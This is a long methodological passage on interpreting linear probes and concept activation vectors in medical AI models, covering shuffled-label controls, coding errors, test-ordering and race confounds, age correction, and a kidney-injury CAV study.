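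A newer design deals with this problem by shuffling labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would let the model recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and subtracted their AUC from that of the probes trained on the real labels. The difference was positive for all 50 probes, averaging 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

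In the diabetes example, the equivalent control shuffles the diabetes labels separately among patients with hypertension and patients without it. A probe trained on the shuffled labels would still reach an AUC of 0.75, because hypertension alone predicts diabetes that well. The real probe reaches 0.999, so about 0.25 of its AUC comes from something other than hypertension. The control only works for correlated variables that the researcher has thought of and recorded.

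### Untrained networks and counts of codes

A linear classifier can detect a diagnosis from the patient embeddings of an untrained network. For example, suppose each medical code has a random vector of length 1 in 448 dimensions, and each patient's embedding is the sum of the vectors for the codes in the record. Projecting this sum onto the diabetes vector gives a score. The diabetes code adds 1 to the score if it is present, and each other code adds a random amount with a typical size of 1/√448. Fifty other codes therefore add noise of about √(50/448) = 0.33, so the score identifies patients with the diabetes code with an AUC of about 0.98.

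A probe on a trained model should therefore be compared with the same probe on an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but random weights. This comparison shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the input and the architecture. Hewitt and Liang recommend control tasks as a complement to such baselines, to measure how much a probe can memorise. A harder test for the embedding is to delete the diabetes codes from the input and see whether a probe can still predict the diagnosis from the rest of the record.

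That harder test also needs a baseline, because any classifier can predict diabetes from metformin and repeated glucose tests. A bag-of-codes baseline gives a classifier only the number of times each code appears. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026) used one to predict death or readmission in MIMIC-IV. The table gives the paper's AUCs for this baseline, which uses decision trees, and for linear classifiers on three sets of frozen embeddings. CLMBR-T is a model trained on the coded records of 2.57 million patients, and Mistral-7B is a general language model that received the records as text.

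| Input to the classifier | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of codes | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| CLMBR-T, frozen | 0.793 | 0.724 | 0.881 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B, frozen | 0.778 | 0.718 | 0.848 | 0.703 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on records, then frozen | 0.794 | 0.735 | 0.871 | 0.726 |

None of the frozen models beats decision trees trained on code counts on all four tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the frozen models, because decision trees can combine codes in ways that a linear classifier cannot, and because Gupta and colleagues could translate only 79.4 percent of the events into CLMBR-T's vocabulary. Still, an AUC of 0.79 from a linear classifier on a large model's embeddings seems less impressive when code counts give 0.82.

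### Replacing the names of medical concepts

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of medical terms contributes to prediction. For their main system, tEHR, they wrote each record as text, trained Mistral-7B further on such records, and then fine-tuned it for each task. In one variant, they replaced each concept's name with a fixed, meaningless identifier. In another, they scrambled the names so that events had plausible but wrong names of the same broad type.

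| Concept names | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| Scrambled | 0.791 | 0.705 | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Meaningless identifiers | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.873 | 0.736 |

The losses were far larger than the variation between training runs, which was mostly about 0.001 to 0.002. This is good evidence that the system draws on what Mistral-7B had learned about medical words. With meaningless identifiers, the system did worse than counting codes on three of the four tasks.

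Even so, the model kept much of its performance without correct names. Its AUC of 0.873 for death in hospital is high given that it could not identify diagnoses by name. The altered records retained age, sex, transfers between wards, the order of events and the numerical values, and the identifiers still showed when a concept recurred. A probe study could use the same controls to measure how much of its AUC depends on medical meaning. The results for tEHR do not measure this directly, because fine-tuning changed the model for each task, whereas a probe leaves it frozen.

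### A high AUC that was not about the patient

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021) shows how a probe can score above 0.9 without the information it was supposed to find. Lehman, Jain and colleagues tested whether a language model trained on hospital notes would reveal which patients had which conditions. They inserted invented names where the real ones had been removed from MIMIC-III and trained BERT on the resulting notes. They then gave the model sentences stating that a named patient has a certain condition, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings to tell true sentences from false ones.

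For conditions defined by ICD codes, the probe's average AUC was 0.917, and it rose to 0.932 when the input contained only the condition and not the patient's name. In a related test, ranking conditions by how common they are, with no model, gave 0.926. The AUC measured how well each patient's real conditions ranked above the others. Common conditions are more often real, so the probe needed to learn little more than which conditions are common. An ordinary BERT not trained on the notes reached 0.917 without names, which also suggests that the notes contributed little.

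Lehman and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each of 200 conditions, so that a condition's frequency could no longer help. The average AUCs for groups of 50 conditions ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 across the models. They conclude that simple probes could not meaningfully link patients to conditions, though they don't rule out stronger attacks.

The result provides little evidence about embeddings of the notes themselves, because the probes received only a name and so tested whether BERT had memorised facts about individuals. Predicting a diagnosis from the embedding of a discharge summary is much easier, since the summary usually mentions the diagnosis. Studies of such probes should compute the AUC within each diagnosis, and check that the AUC falls when the input that supposedly matters is removed.

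### Findings on X-rays in Harrison.Rad 1.5

Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a language model that drafts radiology reports from X-ray images. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in its hidden states that correspond to findings such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. They mainly used differences of means, with logistic probes as an alternative. On held-out data, the average AUC was 0.873 for 17 findings on chest X-rays and 0.895 for 24 findings on bone and joint X-rays. AUCs for individual chest findings ranged from 0.776 for fluid around the lungs to 0.999 for scoliosis, a curved spine.

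These are strong results for readout, but Mall and colleagues report no shuffled-label or random-direction control. They also assigned each finding to the layer where its direction worked best, apparently on the same held-out data. Choosing the best of many layers inflates the AUC even with random labels. With 20 positive and 20 negative images and 30 independent layers, the best AUC under random labels would average 0.69. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the actual inflation is smaller, and it can't account for values near 0.9. A shuffled-label control that repeated the choice of layer would measure this inflation.

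The cosines between the directions are harder to interpret. Mall and colleagues found high values for related findings, such as 0.77 between collapsed and consolidated lung tissue, and concluded that the model organises findings as a radiologist would. But central venous catheters and breathing tubes, which often occur in the same very sick patients, also had a cosine of 0.75. Differences of means can align simply because two findings occur in the same patients. In the diabetes example, the true axes for diabetes and hypertension are at right angles, yet their difference-of-means directions have a cosine of 0.80. Their discriminants have a cosine of only 0.21, so repeating Mall and colleagues' comparison with the logistic probes would be informative.

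### Readable information that a model does not use

Mall and colleagues caution that "decoding alone does not establish that the model uses that concept" when it forms an answer, so they also tried adding each direction to the model's hidden states and subtracting it. Subtraction lowered the model's score for the finding's name in all 41 cases, but addition raised it in only 19. For a loose fragment in a joint, the classifier's AUC was 0.999, yet adding the direction made the model less likely to name the finding.

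The risk score in the three-dimensional example did not depend on the heart failure direction, and a real layer can have many directions like that. Suppose a linear layer computes 19 scores from an embedding of 448 numbers, the sizes in the network of Escudié and colleagues. If W is the layer's weight matrix, adding a vector v to a patient's embedding changes the scores by Wv. Because W has only 19 rows, Wv is zero for at least 429 linearly independent directions v.

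Those directions can contain information that the network does not use. Networks often carry details of the input forward because nothing in training removes them, and the random code vectors show how easily a probe can read such details. A network may also use information that a linear probe cannot find, for instance if its next layer responds to a combination of two coordinates that no single direction reveals. A probe's failure is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

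## What else a diagnosis direction may be tracking

The diabetes direction in the two-coordinate example contained some hypertension because the two conditions often occur together. Anything that accompanies a diagnosis code can enter its direction in the same way, including coding habits, the tests doctors order, the patient's age or race, and the hospital's note templates. Testing on held-out patients or comparing against shuffled labels does not expose this problem, because the same things accompany the code in new patients.

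### Errors in the codes

*Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 280 studies that compared diagnosis codes with a reference source, most often the patient's chart. Across the middle half of the results, 44 to 91 percent of patients with a disease had its code (sensitivity), and 59 to 91 percent of patients with the code had the disease (positive predictive value). Codes are also missing in MIMIC-III, where *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) estimates that coders underused the most frequent codes by up to 35 percent.

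Purely random errors do little harm to a difference-of-means direction. Let p be the share of coded patients who have the disease and q the share of uncoded patients who have it. If miscoded patients are otherwise typical of their true group, then

$$\mu_{\text{coded}} - \mu_{\text{uncoded}} = (p - q)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average embeddings of patients with and without the disease. The offset gets shorter but points the same way. The AUC does suffer, because its distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. With p = 0.63 and q near zero, a direction that separates true cases with an AUC of 0.95 scores only 0.78 against the codes.

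Real coding errors are seldom random, though. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, checked codes for 23 conditions against charts at the University of California, Los Angeles. The average predictive value was 0.90, but it was 0.63 for hyperthyroidism and 0.75 for osteoporosis. Many of the false osteoporosis codes came from doctors who had ordered a test and had to enter some diagnosis with the order, or whose patients had borderline results. If a quarter of coded patients are of this kind, the offset becomes

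$$0.75\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0) + 0.25\,(\mu_t - \mu_0)$$

where μ_t is the average for people whose doctors suspected osteoporosis wrongly. Part of the "osteoporosis direction" would then be a direction for having one's bones checked. The 0.75 is a rough figure, since it rests on about 20 charts and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.91. Requiring two codes instead of one raised the average predictive value to 0.94 at the cost of 38 percent of the cases, and for osteoporosis it made no difference.

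Codes can also be missing more often for some patients than for others. *Accuracy of ICD Influenza Discharge Diagnosis Codes in Hospitalized Adults* reports that a Spanish programme tested 13,545 hospital patients for influenza, and that 1,385 of the 2,257 who tested positive, or 61 percent, had no influenza code. Older patients were more likely to get the code, so a direction computed from coded cases would partly track old age even if influenza were equally common at all ages. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn about coders carrying over codes from earlier stays, which would similarly make a direction partly track previous hospitalization.

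### The tests that doctors order

A record contains a test result only if someone ordered the test, and doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well test orders alone predicted three-year survival in all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the presence of a test in the record, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

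They then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival, where timing meant the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. Of the 174 tests where either helped, timing was the better predictor for 118. Timing can predict survival because few people have blood drawn at 4 am unless they are already very ill. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4 percent survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, survival was 93.0 percent with an abnormally low count and 91.4 percent with a high one.

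Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time, so the results do not mean that timing would predict better than a full set of laboratory values. Some of the effect of the hour of testing may be biological, because certain blood values rise and fall over the day. But the study makes it likely that a model trained on whole records will learn a lot about doctors' suspicions. FlatASCEND, for instance, receives every laboratory test as an event, so its input includes both the result and the fact that the test was done.

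The number of entries in a patient's record also reflects how sick the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014). Patients in the fourth class of a standard illness scale had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in the healthiest class, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. If a patient's embedding is the sum of the vectors for their codes, sicker patients will therefore tend to have longer vectors. Researchers who keep only patients with plenty of data also end up with an unusually sick sample.

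Researchers could separate the effect of ordering a test from the effect of its result by replacing every result in the records with only a note that the test took place, embedding the altered records, and applying the original direction without refitting it. If the AUC for a diagnosis hardly fell, the direction would depend mostly on which tests doctors ordered. A large fall would be harder to interpret, because the model might embed the unfamiliar input poorly.

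### Race in notes and X-rays

An embedding can still encode a characteristic after explicit mentions of it are deleted from the record. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes and trained classifiers to distinguish Black patients from White patients. The best AUC was 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 at Columbia University's hospital in New York. Some of the predictive words named conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle-cell disease. Others, such as "reddened" and "pale", predicted that a patient was White, possibly because nurses notice or record these signs less often on dark skin. When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC on MIMIC-III was still 0.73.

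They also report that 42 physicians guessed race from such notes with only 54 percent accuracy, and conclude that models can detect what experts cannot. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the model was only about 50 percent accurate on the notes the physicians read. Each physician read ten notes, chosen so that the model had classified four correctly and four wrongly and was unsure about two.

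In a simulation, Adam and colleagues took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC-III and randomly assigned half of them an imaginary condition that called for treatment. They then made up treatment decisions that favoured White patients and trained a linear classifier to predict those decisions from the condition and the redacted notes. When White patients with the condition received treatment 30 percentage points more often than Black patients with it, the classifier recommended treatment to White patients nearly 10 points more often. Race became part of the direction for treatment even though it had no connection with the condition. If doctors assign a diagnosis unequally by race, race can also become part of the direction for that diagnosis's code.

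Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that a probe for race cannot show whether race affects a given model's diagnoses, because a probe can detect race even when it doesn't affect them. They trained networks to detect diseases on chest X-rays, froze the networks, and fitted a new final layer to predict race. The published version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, gives these AUCs for CheXpert, a set of 127,118 X-rays.

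| What the frozen network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained only on photographs did as well as the disease detectors, so these AUCs are no evidence that learning to detect disease taught them anything about race.

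Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. They then looked at the directions along which the embeddings varied most. The main direction clearly separated X-rays with fluid around the lungs from clear ones. Men and women did not differ significantly along it. White patients did not differ significantly from Asian or Black patients, but Asian and Black patients did differ significantly from each other. Patients also differed by age, with younger patients clustering with the clear X-rays.

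This is fairly good evidence that the main disease direction in that network was not mostly a race direction. But the analysis covered only the first four of 1,024 possible directions, and Black patients differed from the other two groups along the second. The network's output for fluid around the lungs also differed by race. Other models may behave differently. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), the same group found shifts between sexes or races in ten of twelve comparisons of a general-purpose X-ray model's features.

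A more direct approach is to remove a characteristic from the embeddings and measure how much performance the diagnosis classifier loses. Kim, Kim and colleagues did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) for 24 characteristics, ten X-ray findings and six models, using 230,697 images from the Boston hospital where MIMIC's data were collected. They predicted each coordinate of the embedding from the characteristic, subtracted the prediction, and retrained a linear classifier for each finding on what remained.

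| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the embedding | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

How strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in the losses. The characteristic that was easiest to read mattered least. The strongest correlates of the diagnosis code are therefore the first candidates to check for what a diagnosis direction might be tracking.

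The subtraction removes only what a linear method can find. A small neural network could still predict sex from the adjusted embeddings with an AUC of 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also retrained the classifiers after each subtraction, so correlated information could partly replace what they had removed. A small drop in performance therefore does not prove that the original classifier made no use of race.

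### Age and Alzheimer's disease

Age is a harder case than race because it is strongly associated with many diseases. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings from BrainIAC, a model of brain scans, using 13,218 scans from 1,974 people in a North American study of Alzheimer's disease. The aim was to label each of the 161 working features with the clinical variable it tracked best. Brains shrink with age even without Alzheimer's disease, so a feature that tracks ageing will also correlate with the diagnosis.

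Their remedy was the partial correlation, which estimates how a feature f and a diagnosis d would correlate among people of the same age a:

$$r_{fd \cdot a} = \frac{r_{fd} - r_{fa}\, r_{da}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{fa}^2}\;\sqrt{1 - r_{da}^2}}$$

Each r on the right is an ordinary correlation, here computed on ranks. If age has a correlation of 0.5 with a feature and 0.4 with the diagnosis, age alone produces a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 between the feature and the diagnosis. An observed correlation of 0.2 would then give a partial correlation of zero, and an observed correlation of 0.3 would give 0.13.

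Seven features were labeled "Alzheimer's" with the correction, but none were without it, because every feature then correlated more strongly with age than with the diagnosis. Nerrise and colleagues used these seven features to predict which of 926 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, and got an AUC of 0.720. As a negative control, they did the same with 13 features labeled as other conditions, such as diabetes and depression, and got an AUC of 0.507.

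The control was perhaps too easy to beat. Sixteen features picked at random reached only 0.574, so most features in this dictionary predict very little, whatever their label. Features that are active more often also tend to predict better, and the 16 most active ones reached 0.746. A fairer control would use comorbidity features that are active as often as the Alzheimer's features.

After correction for age, features were still associated with other factors that accompany the diagnosis. Twenty-six of the 161 features were associated with taking memantine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Nerrise and colleagues suggest that such drugs affect the structure of the brain, but the association could also arise because people with more advanced disease take them. Between 11 and 29 features in each layer were associated with the make of the scanner.

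Partial correlation works best for variables that are recorded exactly, such as age. Severity of illness is much harder to measure. Suppose severity, rather than age, explains the whole correlation of 0.2 in the example, and half the variance in the available severity score is noise. The score's correlations with the feature and the diagnosis then fall to 0.35 and 0.28, and the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.11 instead of zero. About half of the spurious association remains after the correction, and it would be highly statistically significant in a large study.

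### Testing at another hospital

Some signals that accompany a diagnosis are specific to one institution. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) lists note templates, separators, standard phrases and local coding habits among the signals that can predict outcomes at one institution and mislead a model elsewhere. In the study of nursing notes, "kosher" and "Hebrew" were among the ten strongest signs of White race at Columbia but not in Boston. Applying a direction at a second hospital without refitting it is a good test for this kind of artefact. Nerrise and colleagues' features passed this test on 1,266 scans from an Australian study. The features' age-corrected correlations with the diagnosis were similar in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets.

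The test cannot detect traits that accompany a diagnosis everywhere. Alzheimer's patients are old in Australia too, and doctors in most hospitals order more tests for sicker patients. For example, Glocker and colleagues found that their network wrongly labeled 23 percent of Black patients in CheXpert as free of findings, compared with 20 percent of patients overall. A network trained on X-rays from the Boston hospital made the same error at the same rate. The difference disappeared only when they resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease, which suggests that it came from the make-up of the test set rather than from either network.

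Resampling cannot correct wrong labels. It also repeats the same patients when a group is small, so intervals from a resampled test set can look far more precise than they are. Only 7 percent of the CheXpert X-rays came from Black patients. After resampling, the 95 percent interval for the share of their clear X-rays correctly recognised as clear shrank from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82, although the study added no new patients.

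### Matched patients and negative controls

Matching, as in the proposed test for antibiotic resistance, deals with confounders before anyone computes a direction. The kidney-injury study in the next section uses a version of this. Unlike the standard regression adjustments, matching doesn't assume that age or severity has a straight-line effect, but exact matches quickly become scarce as characteristics are added. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, so in a study with a few hundred cases, many cases will have no exact match. Matching also doesn't adjust for characteristics that nobody recorded, such as how worried the doctor was.

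Negative controls can reveal some of what matching misses. A researcher repeats the procedure for a concept that should have nothing to do with the disease, such as the weekday of a blood test. But Agniel and colleagues found that patients with a normal white cell count on a Sunday had about the same survival, 87.8 percent, as patients with an abnormal count on a Wednesday. If a direction for "weekend test" has a cosine with the sepsis direction well above what shuffled labels produce, the sepsis direction probably includes some sign of urgent care, even after matching. A cosine near zero would be reassuring about weekday effects, but not about other traces of care.

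### Whether care is part of the concept

Tests and treatments can reasonably be considered part of a diagnosis, although the discussion so far has assumed they are contaminants. The need for vasopressors is part of the definition of septic shock, so a direction that ignored those drugs would be a poor match for what doctors mean by the term. Many diagnoses are working labels for a cluster of signs, test results and treatments. Agniel and colleagues themselves object to calling care processes noise. They argue that a test at 4 am reflects a physician's experience and examination of the patient, which the record often contains in no other form. On this view, a correlation between a heart failure direction and diuretic prescriptions confirms that the direction tracks the concept, and matching patients on diuretics would remove part of that concept along with the confounding.

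This argument shows that a direction can correlate with care and still represent a diagnosis. How much that helps depends on what the direction is for. A hospital can use a direction that combines disease with care to predict how many beds it will need. Such a direction is unsuitable for finding missed diagnoses, because a patient whose doctor never suspected heart failure has no record of diuretics or a heart ultrasound and so will score low. The argument also covers only care that belongs to the disease, so it doesn't support a direction that tracks race, the make of a scanner or a billing habit.

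Patients whose disease went unrecognised could help show whether a diagnosis direction tracks the disease or doctors' recognition of it. The Spanish influenza programme could provide such patients, because it tested everyone enrolled whether or not the doctor suspected influenza. A researcher could compute an influenza direction from patients with the code, then score the 1,385 who had a positive test but no code. If the direction tracks the infection, they should score well above patients with similar symptoms and a negative test. If the two groups score the same, it tracks doctors' recognition of influenza. The records would have to exclude the programme's test results and entries made after the diagnosis, which can reveal it when a whole stay is embedded.

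## Concept activation vectors in a kidney-injury model

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) for image classifiers and a way to measure how a prediction changes with a small step along a CAV. This derivative can show whether a model uses a direction, which an AUC cannot. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, applied the method to a network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

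### From examples to a derivative

To build a CAV for stripes, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and random photographs as controls. The concept need not be one of the model's own labels, and 30 pictures from an image search were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' tests. The researcher then trains a linear probe to distinguish the two sets using the model's hidden states at one layer. The CAV, v, is the probe's direction, scaled to length one.

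The next step concerns the prediction. Let a be the hidden state for some input x, and let h(a) be the score that the rest of the network computes from it, for example the score for "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \varepsilon v) - h(a)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of the state. S(x) is therefore the rise in the score per unit of distance for a very small move of the state towards the concept. A positive value means that a little more of the concept would raise the score for this input, not that the concept is present in the input.

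In the three-dimensional example, the risk score was the first coordinate minus the second, so its gradient is (1, −1, 0) for every patient. Its derivative along the heart failure direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, which confirms that the model does not use that direction.

Kim and colleagues define a class's TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") as the share of its inputs with a positive S(x). Because any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector, they refit the CAV against many different control sets, typically 500, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

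They checked the method on networks trained with photographs captioned with the class name, which was sometimes wrong. A network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed whether it relied on the picture or the text, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. They also tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mildest grade, the score was high for a kind of aneurysm typical of the next grade up. This fits the model's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

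### Hospital stays hour by hour

Mincu and colleagues divided the records of 47,296 adults in MIMIC-III into one-hour steps with 70,770 possible inputs, including drugs, laboratory values and vital signs. Their recurrent network has three layers, each of which updates its hidden state every hour from the new inputs and its previous state. It predicted whether a patient would have a kidney injury within 48 hours with an AUC of 0.798.

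A clinical concept can develop over many hours, so the researchers built CAVs in three ways. The first used only the hidden state at the end of a chosen time window. The second used each hidden state in the window as a separate example, and the third used the change in the hidden state from the start of the window to the end. The researchers matched controls to patients with the concept on age, sex, length of stay, death in hospital and time until the kidney injury.

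They counted a CAV as significant if its classifier did better on held-out data than classifiers trained on permuted labels, with 1,000 permutations in all. This control was essential because each layer has 200 units and some CAVs came from only 130 or 161 examples, so few that a classifier could separate them under almost any labelling.

Mincu and colleagues also tried the method on artificial data with a known answer. They generated 10,000 series, each with ten noisy measurements and two hidden concepts. When a concept switched on, it added a wave to its own five measurements and turned on its own label. As expected, the network's prediction of the second label was sensitive to the second concept but hardly at all to the first. Because the two concepts were independent and affected separate measurements, the test could not show whether the method confuses concepts that tend to occur together,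 as they usually do in hospital patients.

### Results for four concepts

The clinical concepts were kidney injury, NSAIDs (a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys), antibiotics as a stand-in for infection, and sex. The table gives the range of AUCs across layers and ways of building the CAV.

| Concept | Concept group | Control group | AUC on held-out data | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
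| Kidney injury | Normal kidneys, then injury | No injury | 0.87–0.97 | Clearly positive |
| NSAIDs | NSAID, then injury | Injury without an NSAID | 0.71–0.91 | Small |
| Antibiotics | Antibiotic, then injury | Injury without an antibiotic | 0.69–0.73 | Present |
| Sex | Women with injury | Men with injury | 0.45–0.62, not significant | Not reported |

The kidney-injury concept is circular by design, because the network was trained to predict kidney injury. It served as a sanity check, which the method passed. But when Mincu and colleagues applied the CAVs to every hour of new patients' stays, the CAV built from the final state correctly classified only about 30 percent of the injured patients' hours. They suspect it was overfitted to the moment of injury. However, they counted every hour of an injured patient's stay as positive, including hours when the kidneys still worked normally, so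 some of the classifications they scored as errors may be correct. The CAV built from the whole window did better, possibly in part because it picked up traits that last the whole stay, such as general poor health.

Prescriptions are among the network's inputs, so it is less impressive that the NSAID classifiers were all significant. For the CAV built from the last 24 hours, the AUC fell from 0.88 in the first layer to 0.71 in the third, so the information became harder to read as the network processed it. The CAV was also not very specific. Shortly before their kidney injury, the hidden states of control patients, who had received no NSAID, moved along it about as much as those of patients who had received one.

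Mincu and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect on predicted risk: the CAV may not represent NSAIDs properly, or the network may make little use of them. The choice of controls could also explain it. Suppose the score is a linear function of the hidden state, h(a) = g·a + c, as it is in the last layer before the conversion to a probability. If the concept's direction is the difference of means, then

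$$g \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \bar h_1 - \bar h_0$$

where the right side is the average score of the concept group minus that of the controls. The derivative is then just a comparison of the two groups' predicted risks, which anyone could make without a vector. Both NSAID groups consist of patients about to have a kidney injury, so a good model gives both of them high scores. The derivative will be close to zero even if the network treats NSAIDs as a serious risk factor.

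The equation holds only approximately for Mincu and colleagues' CAVs, which came from classifiers and from all three layers. The researchers also had a reason to include only patients with kidney injury, since otherwise the groups might differ in kidney injury as well as in exposure to the drug. A better comparison for this question would match patients on their condition before the drug and ignore what happened to their kidneys afterwards.

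If patients on antibiotics were sicker than the controls in ways the matching missed, their predicted risk would be higher and, by the same equation, so would the derivative. The drugs on the list include vancomycin, gentamicin and colistin, which can themselves damage the kidneys. The antibiotics result could therefore reflect infection, the drugs or severe illness, and the AUCs of about 0.7 do not distinguish between them.

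CAVs also test only the concepts someone thinks of. In a separate analysis, Mincu and colleagues removed the inputs one at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Of the 15 inputs with the largest effects, 14 recorded only that an observation or test was present, whatever its value, and three of these concerned dialysis. They caution that this ranking may be unreliable when inputs are of different types. Still, it suggests the network relied heavily on evidence of what care patients had received, and a CAV for "closely monitored patient" might have been more revealing than one for NSAIDs.

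### The null result for sex

Mincu and colleagues tested sex as a concept because an earlier kidney-injury model with the same architecture had performed worse on women. Their network did about equally well on both sexes, with an AUC of 0.862 for women and 0.845 for men. The network did not take sex as an input, and no CAV for sex was significant.

They still warn against concluding that the network ignores sex. The patients may have been too varied for a difference to stand out, or the chosen hours may not have included the hours when men and women differ. The sample was also small. Each sex had 500 hourly states, about ten per patient, so the states came from roughly 50 women and 50 men. With so few patients, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.06 under random labels, so the test would miss a true AUC of 0.60 about half the time.

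The null result does suggest that no patient had hours in both the training and the held-out data. Because a patient's recorded sex is the same at every hour, such an overlap would probably have raised the AUCs, but the CAVs built from whole windows had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.52.

Mincu and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, that "the user might be tuning the CAV building until a concept surfaces". Their study had three ways to build a CAV, three layers and three ways to sample hours, or 27 combinations in all. If these were independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 75 percent even with meaningless labels. The tests are strongly correlated, so the real probability is lower, but it can quickly rise back to that level if an analyst also varies the time window and the definition of the concept. The permuted-label control prevents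 this only if it repeats the whole search with the permuted labels.

### Layers that disagree and concepts that mix

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that CAV results can depend on which layer a study reports. They proved that steps along CAVs in two layers can have the same effect for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly along the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. They also tested 16 concepts on six classes in an image classifier. For 14 percent of the concept-class pairs, at least a quarter of the layers with significant scores gave the opposite result from the rest on whether the concept raised or lowered the class score.

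Their second finding concerns concepts that occur together. They generated pictures of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles. The TCAV score for "red" was high, yet the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it probably did not use redness. The CAV for "red" also partly encoded "triangle", much as the diabetes direction partly encoded hypertension. In a patient record, a high score for antibiotics could likewise come from low blood pressure or fever.

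A medical example is more worrying because the results looked sensible. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random images as controls, the classifiers used to build the CAVs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. With images that lacked the sign as controls, accuracy rose to 60 to 75 percent, but CAVs with opposite meanings became the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a positive cosine similarity only with the CAV for irregular blood vessels. This probably happened because both used the same controls, which makes the offsets more similar whatever the concepts are.

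Neither set of CAVs seemed to represent the intended signs, but both gave high TCAV scores for irregular features in melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set can produce meaningful scores. A score that matches medical knowledge is therefore poor evidence that its CAV represents the intended sign.

### Classifier directions and the sign of the derivative

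Pahde and colleagues, who found that differences of means matched planted concepts better than classifier weights did, also examined what this means for sensitivity. The algebra of rescaling explains part of the problem. If an invertible matrix M stretches a layer and the next layer compensates, the gradient g becomes M⁻ᵀg. A difference of means δ becomes Mδ, so the derivative along it does not change:

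$$(M^{-\top} g) \cdot (M\delta) = g \cdot \delta$$

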